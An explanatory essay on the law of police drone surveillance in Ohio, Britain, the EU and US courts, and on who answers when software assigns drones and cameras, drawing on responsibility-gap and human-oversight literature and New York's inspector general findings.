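American police have to follow state law as well as the Constitution. Ohio has one of the newest statutes on drones, in force since 6 October 2026. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.61* (2026), officers need a warrant to fly a drone into a house or other place, or to observe its interior with one, if they would need a warrant to enter and search it. *Synopsis of Senate Committee Amendments* (Marcy, 2026) lists the exceptions that a state senate committee added to the bill in June, including one for evidence in imminent danger of destruction and one for collecting information from a public area.

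If Ohio officers needed a warrant and didn't get one, prosecutors can't use the footage or anything learned from it in a criminal case. That gives police a reason to comply when they hope to convict somebody, but it doesn't help a bystander who is never charged. Courts might still allow such footage in civil cases. Karp reports that Michigan's Supreme Court let a township use warrantless drone photographs against a couple in a civil case and declined to decide whether taking them had been an unreasonable search.

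Lawsuits can produce stricter local rules. Residents of Sonoma County, California, sued over the county's use of drones to look for building and land-use violations. One of them had learned that a drone photographed her outdoor bath and shower. Bosch (2026) reports in *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California* that under a settlement, the county must now get a warrant or the resident's consent for most such surveillance of homes. The settlement applies to code enforcement, not to police answering emergency calls.

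The Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. When police action counts as a search for evidence, officers generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. Most disputes about tracking are therefore about whether it counts as a search at all. These are the main rulings:

| Case | What police used | Period | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knotts (1983) | Radio beeper, with officers following the car | One journey | No |
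| Jones (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | Yes, because police trespassed on the car |
| Carpenter (2018) | Phone company's location records | 7 days | Yes |
| Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle (2021) | Daytime photographs of most of a city | At least 45 days of stored images | Yes |
| Chatrie (2026) | Google's record of a phone's location | 2 hours | Yes |

The Fourth Circuit decided the Baltimore case by distinguishing between following someone briefly and being able to reconstruct their habits. The planes' images showed each person as a single dot, and the planes didn't fly at night. The court still held that the surveillance was a search, because most people start and end the day at home, so analysts could trace a dot to a house in the evening and pick it up there the next morning. The judges split eight to seven, and the ruling binds courts only in Maryland and four other states.

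The US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* is harder to apply to drones. After a bank robbery, police used a warrant to obtain location records from Google for phones near the bank. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of records was not a search. The Court disagreed, reasoning that even brief monitoring can reveal someone's family, political or religious life.

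EFF reads *Chatrie* as making even short-term surveillance of people's movements a search when it uses location data. That doesn't settle whether following someone with a drone is a search, because the phone records in *Chatrie* came from a database that covered hundreds of millions of people and let police trace past movements. A drone can't show where someone was before it began following them. Phones also go into homes and doctors' surgeries, where a drone overhead can't follow. Briefly following someone live by drone over public streets is probably still not a search, but since *Chatrie* police would be unwise to rely on brevity alone.

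### A robbery call and a woman walking home

Suppose a shop assistant reports an armed robbery, and software sends a drone that arrives two minutes later. A woman who had nothing to do with the robbery is waiting for a taxi across the road. The software zooms in until her face is recognisable. She gives up on the taxi and walks home, and the drone follows her for ten minutes.

In Britain, the police need no authorisation for the flight to the shop, because it is an immediate response to events. The same is probably true of the zoom and the first minute or two of following the woman, since the robber might be getting away. By the fifth minute, the police are tracking one woman's movements rather than watching a robbery, and the exemption is much weaker if the drone is covert and they could have reached a senior officer by telephone.

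Under the EU rule, neither the zoom nor the pursuit needs authorisation by itself, because software can follow a grey coat without identifying the person wearing it. If the software compares the woman's face with a database during the flight, the whole Article 5 procedure applies. Armed robbery is on the list of serious crimes, so police looking for a known robber might be allowed to check whether she was that person. Searching a database just to find out who she is would be much harder to justify.

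An Ohio officer would probably not need a warrant to film the woman with a drone on public streets. That changes if the drone films her through a window after she gets home. Using a thermal camera could also require a warrant, even with the curtains closed, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that using a thermal imager to detect heat from a home was a search.

A pilot who approved the original flight approved a response to a robbery, and none of the later steps existed then. Software could detect some of the points at which police might need a fresh authorisation:

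| Point in the flight | Where authorisation might be needed | Could software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone leaves the shop to follow one person | Britain, if covert and no longer an immediate response | Usually, from the drone's position and the figure it keeps in view |
| A senior officer would have had time to answer | Britain, if covert | Partly, with a clock and a duty roster |
| The software checks a face against a database during the flight | EU | Yes, because the software runs the check |
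| The camera sees inside a home | Ohio; Britain, if covert | Often, from a map and the camera's angle |
| Someone combines the footage with other records | US states bound by the Baltimore ruling, if the result is a long enough record | Only if the records stay in systems that log their use |

The face check is the easiest point to control. A department could lock the function until somebody enters an authorisation number or records why the case is too urgent to wait, which would start a 24-hour deadline for requesting authorisation. The British test is much harder to automate because it depends on what the police are trying to do and whether they had a reasonable chance to seek authorisation first. For example, an officer could use the same ten-minute flight to search urgently for a robber or to watch a woman out of curiosity.

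Fixed limits like those for a drone over a march can still trigger warnings. Software could alert the pilot when the drone has followed one person for a minute or moved 200 metres from the address in the call. The pilot could then fly the drone back to the shop, or keep the person in view while contacting a senior officer. But a pilot shouldn't take the lack of an alert as proof that the flight is lawful.

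*Chatrie* also raises the question of whether one advance approval can cover a search that narrows in stages. A magistrate approved the whole procedure at the start. Google then gave police anonymous data on 19 phone users, further data on nine of them, and the names of three. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unconstitutional, partly because no judge supervised the narrowing, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority left the question to a lower court. If Jackson's view prevails and courts apply it to drones, a warrant to film a crowd might not cover picking out one person and following her home.

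### Whether ten minutes is too short to matter

Police have a reasonable argument that flights like this are lawful and do little harm. Anyone on the pavement could have seen the woman, and an officer could have followed her on foot without a warrant. The trial judge in the Baltimore case relied on earlier rulings that had allowed aerial photography and pole-mounted cameras. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) recounts that the first appeal judges to hear the case also sided with the police, holding that short-term surveillance of public movements did not infringe any legitimate expectation of privacy, before the full court reversed them. The drone may even do less harm than an officer on foot, who would probably frighten the woman more by walking behind her at night.

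The comparison with an officer on foot works only for a single flight. An officer following somebody usually keeps no video. Officers also get tired and cost money, so police can follow only a few people and have to choose them carefully. A drone makes following people cheap enough to become routine. Las Vegas police made about 10,000 drone flights in 2025. If each recorded ten minutes, they would have produced about 1,700 hours of footage, nearly as much as the 1,917 hours that Baltimore's planes collected in their six-month trial.

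Comparing the hours exaggerates the similarity, because each of Baltimore's images covered about 32 square miles, while a drone usually watches a street or two. Most people in Las Vegas would rarely appear in drone footage, but some would appear more often than others. Erricka Bridgeford, one of the Baltimore plaintiffs, leads a group called Ceasefire Baltimore and visits the scenes of shootings as soon as she can. A drone programme that responded to every shooting could film her repeatedly, even though nobody suspected her of anything.

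Repeated recordings can reveal more together than separately, as can footage from 40 cameras in one town. The Fourth Circuit quoted an earlier court's example of a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop for baby supplies. Deleting recordings quickly and forbidding anyone to combine them without authorisation would make it harder for police to infer that she is pregnant.

Deletion and separate records protect a person less when a single journey is revealing. If the woman in the grey coat had walked to a women's refuge instead of going home, one flight would have shown the pilot where she was hiding, even though the drone had never filmed her before.

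## Who answers for a machine's assignment

The woman a drone followed to a refuge might well ask who sent it. The pilot could blame the software, the software's maker could blame the police department's settings, and the department could blame the pilot.

People who call for accountability in such a case may want somebody to be able to explain the decision, which takes records and an understanding of the software. They may want a particular person to have a duty to explain it, whether to a supervisor, a court or the woman herself. Or they may want someone to bear the consequences, such as paying compensation or losing a job. These roles can easily fall to different people. An engineer may be the only person who can explain why the software chose a drone, while the pilot loses their job.

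### An unwatched gate and a parked car

Suppose software controls the cameras at a freight depot. One night a radar picks up movement in a lay-by outside the fence, and the software turns the only camera covering the gate toward it. The camera zooms in on a woman feeding her baby in a parked car and films her for four minutes. Forty seconds after the camera turns, an intruder walks in through the gate and later drives away in a loaded van.

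The depot's owner wants to know why nobody was watching the gate. If the woman ever finds out that she was being watched, she will want to know the reason, but an inquiry into the theft may never address that.

Under approval, the operator saw the message "Camera 3 to lay-by: approve?" and accepted it after four seconds. He will have to explain his decision, but he can truthfully say only that a sensor had detected movement. The manager who chose a system with such a bare message deserves more of the blame for the theft than the operator does. The operator would deserve more of it if the message had added "Gate unwatched for 4 minutes" and he had had time to read it. His approval matters less for the filming, because he couldn't have known about the woman before the camera turned. Whoever let the camera zoom in on people outside the fence is responsible for that, and so is the operator if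 he saw a mother and baby on the screen and left the camera there.

Under notification, the camera turned at once and the operator could only cancel the assignment. Suppose three earlier notices were waiting and he needed 15 seconds to judge each. He would have reached this one after 45 seconds, when the intruder was already inside, so it would be unfair to blame him for the theft. But he would have finished judging it after a minute, and could have spared the woman the last three minutes of filming. The manager chose to let the software move the camera without asking, and should answer for whatever happened before the operator could react.

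Under a standing rule, who must answer for an assignment depends on the rule's terms. If the manager had signed a rule that let any camera leave its post for five minutes, the manager must explain why the rule had no exception for the gate. If the rule required approval before the gate lost its only camera, the software may have moved that camera without approval because it counted a second camera, which had a broken lens, as still covering the gate. In that case, the software's maker or whoever maintained the cameras must explain.

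A written rule makes it easier to find out who decided, as long as somebody at the site wrote it. A depot that kept SAPIENT's standard setup could run for years on settings chosen by an engineer who has never visited the site. With a veto window, the log could record that nobody objected to an assignment even though the operator was out of the room.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

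Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine keeps learning, neither its maker nor its operator can fairly be held morally responsible for what it does, because neither can predict its behaviour. Traditionally, one or the other would answer for it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

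This is less convincing for the depot than it first appears. Although nobody could have predicted that the camera would turn to the lay-by that night, anyone who lets software move the only camera on a gate can predict that the gate will sometimes be unwatched and that a camera near a public road will film passers-by. Similarly, a dog owner who leaves the garden gate open is at fault when the dog bites someone, even though the owner couldn't have known whom it would bite.

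A law could also make the depot's owner compensate the woman even if the owner wasn't to blame, much as employers often have to pay for harm their staff do at work. That would settle who pays, but the woman still wouldn't know why the camera had filmed her. If the camera belonged to a police force, taxpayers would probably pay.

Matthias's argument is stronger for mistakes that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the image-recognition software had learned, from a quirk in its training pictures, to mistake the glow of a phone in a parked car for a cutting torch. If the maker had tested the software thoroughly and the manager had set sensible rules, it would be unfair to blame either of them, unless the same mistake happened again a month later and they had done nothing about the first. This kind of responsibility gap can therefore close after the first incident, provided somebody notices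 and investigates it.

### When the operator takes the blame

People may also blame someone who had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The depot's operator is in a similar position if his screen shows where the camera is going but not what it has left unwatched.

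An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in a case that also fits Elish's description. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, that Uber supervised its drivers poorly, and that its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

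The Uber case also suggests a reply to Elish, because Vasquez wasn't doing her job. If operators never faced consequences, they would have less reason to pay attention. Elish's examples are a few famous accidents, so they show that blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does.

To judge the depot's operator fairly, an investigator would have to find out what he could see, how long he had, and whether he could refuse an assignment without getting into trouble. If he accepted the message while watching football, he should share the blame. The manager should still have to explain why the message didn't mention the gate.

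### When oversight makes bad software acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt software they should have rejected.

The depot's manager might know that one in five of the software's assignments is wrong, but buy the software anyway because an operator has to approve each one. If the operator then accepts nearly everything, most of the wrong assignments will go ahead, and the operator can be blamed for them.

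The experiments with drone operators and airline pilots partly support Green. People often missed bad instructions, but they sometimes stopped the software when they should have. Imperfect oversight can therefore be worth having, but it can't justify using software that would otherwise be unacceptable unless someone has measured how many mistakes the operators catch.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the case before the agency adopts the software. One objection is that this holds software to a higher standard than the people it replaces. Guards who watch screens also miss events, and few employers have to prove how well their guards do. A depot could address this objection by staging the same break-ins for guards working with and without the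 software, and comparing the results.

New York City has adopted part of Green's idea in its POST Act, a law on police surveillance technology. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024) explains that the police must publish a draft policy 90 days before they use a new technology, and that the public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner only has to consider the comments. The policy must describe how the police will audit and oversee the technology, but they don't have to show that this oversight works.

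### Control without a click

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for real control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

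An operator's approval doesn't satisfy either condition by itself. The depot's software chose the lay-by because a camera could gather a lot of information there, and it gave no weight to the privacy of people outside the fence. It therefore failed to track a reason that mattered, whether or not the operator approved. A setting that stopped the camera from zooming in on the public road would have tracked that reason even with no operator on duty. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, a good standing rule can give people more control than an approval button.

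The depot probably fails the tracing condition too. The engineer understands how the software scores assignments but doesn't know the gate, the manager knows the gate but not the scoring, and the operator knows only what is in the message. Training could fix this. Before the depot accepted the system, the system's maker could stage ten incidents and ask the manager to predict where the cameras would go. A manager who got most of them wrong wouldn't be ready to take responsibility for the system.

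These conditions leave open the difficult question of whose reasons count when they conflict. The manager wants the camera to film every movement near the fence, and the woman wants to be left alone. Someone has to decide which of these is a relevant moral reason, and software that followed the manager's wishes perfectly could still wrong her. The conditions also set no threshold for meeting them, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the same depot met them.

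### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the airline pilots who distrusted their automatic systems still missed conflicts.

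Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. At the depot, this would make it harder to blame an operator who lacked training or the authority to refuse.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the only official standard published for high-risk systems covered quality management, so makers still had none that defined effective human oversight.

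Even then, many assignments, including purely military ones, will fall outside these articles. Annex III includes software that dispatches police and other emergency services or sets their priorities, which probably covers a program that sends drones to emergency calls. It generally doesn't include software that turns a security camera at a depot, unless the software also does something on the list, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces.

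In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gives federal agencies guidance on AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision a way to challenge it where appropriate. The memorandum exempts national security systems and doesn't bind city police. A right to challenge a decision would also be little use to the woman in the car, because she doesn't know that anyone filmed her.

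The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean less than approving every attack, although people often cite the directive as requiring such approval. It covers weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply when software sends an unarmed drone to watch a house, even if the pictures later lead to a strike. The commanders who hold military tasking authority still answer for the drone's mission, but not necessarily for each place the software points its camera.

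### What a record needs to hold

Applying any of these rules or arguments to the depot requires knowing what happened that night. SAPIENT's stored messages would show which camera moved but not necessarily who approved the move, and a reviewer would need much more information than that.

| What to record | What it could show about the depot |
|---|---|
| The trigger and the software's confidence in it | Whether one doubtful radar report moved the camera |
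| The alternatives | Whether another camera could have checked the lay-by |
| The coverage given up | That the gate had no other working camera, and for how long |
| The rule in force and who signed it | Whether the software should have asked first |
| The software's version and settings | Whether the maker can reproduce the choice |
| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the message mentioned the gate |
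| The time allowed and the time taken | Whether the operator had a fair chance to refuse or cancel |
| Whether anyone looked | Whether anybody opened the notice or the camera's picture |
| What the operator did, and why | Whether he accepted, changed, cancelled or never responded |
| What happened to the pictures | Who watched, copied or deleted the video of the woman |

The software has to save the alternatives when it makes the choice, because an updated version might score them differently. It may have considered thousands of combinations, but a reviewer could usually judge whether the choice was reasonable from the best three or so.

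The hardest thing to record is whether anyone looked at the assignment, because an operator can click to approve it without looking. Software can also log whether the operator opened the camera's picture and for how long, but that doesn't prove he understood it. If the operator doesn't respond, the log should record that and never count it as approval.

The decision record and the video need different deletion deadlines. A reviewer may need the decision record years later to see whether the same mistake keeps happening. The video of the woman is useful only if she complains or somebody investigates that night, and keeping it longer prolongs the harm to her.

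### What New York's inspector general could not check

New York City's inspector general for the police couldn't assess whether drone flights had followed police department policy because it lacked complete flight records. In May 2024, it asked for the records of every police drone flight since the programme began in 2018. According to the New York City Department of Investigation, partial records arrived on 13 December, five days before the inspector general's report came out. The only flight records covered the Transit Bureau, which mostly used drones to spot people riding on top of trains.

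The NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations Report* counts drone uses each quarter by reason and borough. It shows 3,810 uses between 2019 and September 2024, three-quarters of them in the last nine months of that period. One category, "Public safety, emergency, or other situation with the approval of the Chief of ...", grew from five flights in 2022 to 387 in 2023 and 817 in the first nine months of 2024. The report doesn't separate rescues in this category from flights to watch private parties, which the police had announced they would do over one holiday weekend in 2023.

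Interviews and other documents showed that the policy didn't describe how the police actually launched drones. Under the policy, a senior officer had to request each flight, and a technical unit called TARU had to decide whether it was appropriate. But several units flew their own drones without TARU, and pilots in the drone-as-first-responder programme monitored 911 calls and could launch without any request. A resident who relied on the policy to find out why a drone was flown could therefore have asked TARU about a flight it knew nothing about.

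Where records existed, the inspector general's staff could check whether officers had followed a specific rule. The Transit Bureau's files included 43 requests for special federal permission to fly, which transit officers had submitted themselves, although the policy gave that job to TARU.

The staff also found that some of the drones could do things the policy didn't mention. One model could launch by itself in response to a security alarm, and another could lock its camera onto a person and follow them. The information and records from the police didn't show that they were using these features, but this is only weak reassurance because the flight records came from a single bureau.

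Missing records don't prove that the police misused their drones. NYPD (2025) has since accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations, and by April 2026 it had fully carried out seven, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The new policy, NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), requires a form with an automatic flight log for every mission. It also discloses that drones may automatically track a person or vehicle during a pursuit, under the pilot's supervision.

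The inspector general found that the new policy still doesn't set out who reports to whom or which units are responsible for keeping the data. An automatic flight log should show where a drone went, but the policy doesn't specify whether the form also records what the drone stopped watching or what the pilot knew when the drone launched.

The police now keep drone video for 39 months, up from 30 days under the old policy. This gives an investigator much longer to look into a complaint. But the new policy also lets police run still images from the video through facial recognition, so they could identify an innocent passer-by more than three years later.

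Other cities have similar problems. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague and missing data in San Francisco police flight records while the city's Police Commission was working on a more permissive drone policy. New Orleans will require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). If those reports contain only totals, as New York's do, they won't show who decided on a flight or why.

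Besides good records, inspectors need a rule to compare them with. Cleveland (2026), in *Report card*, found that the police in Rochester, New York, and the local sheriff's office both have federal permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but neither has a written policy for such flights. An inspector there could collect every flight log and still not know whether a pilot had broken a rule.
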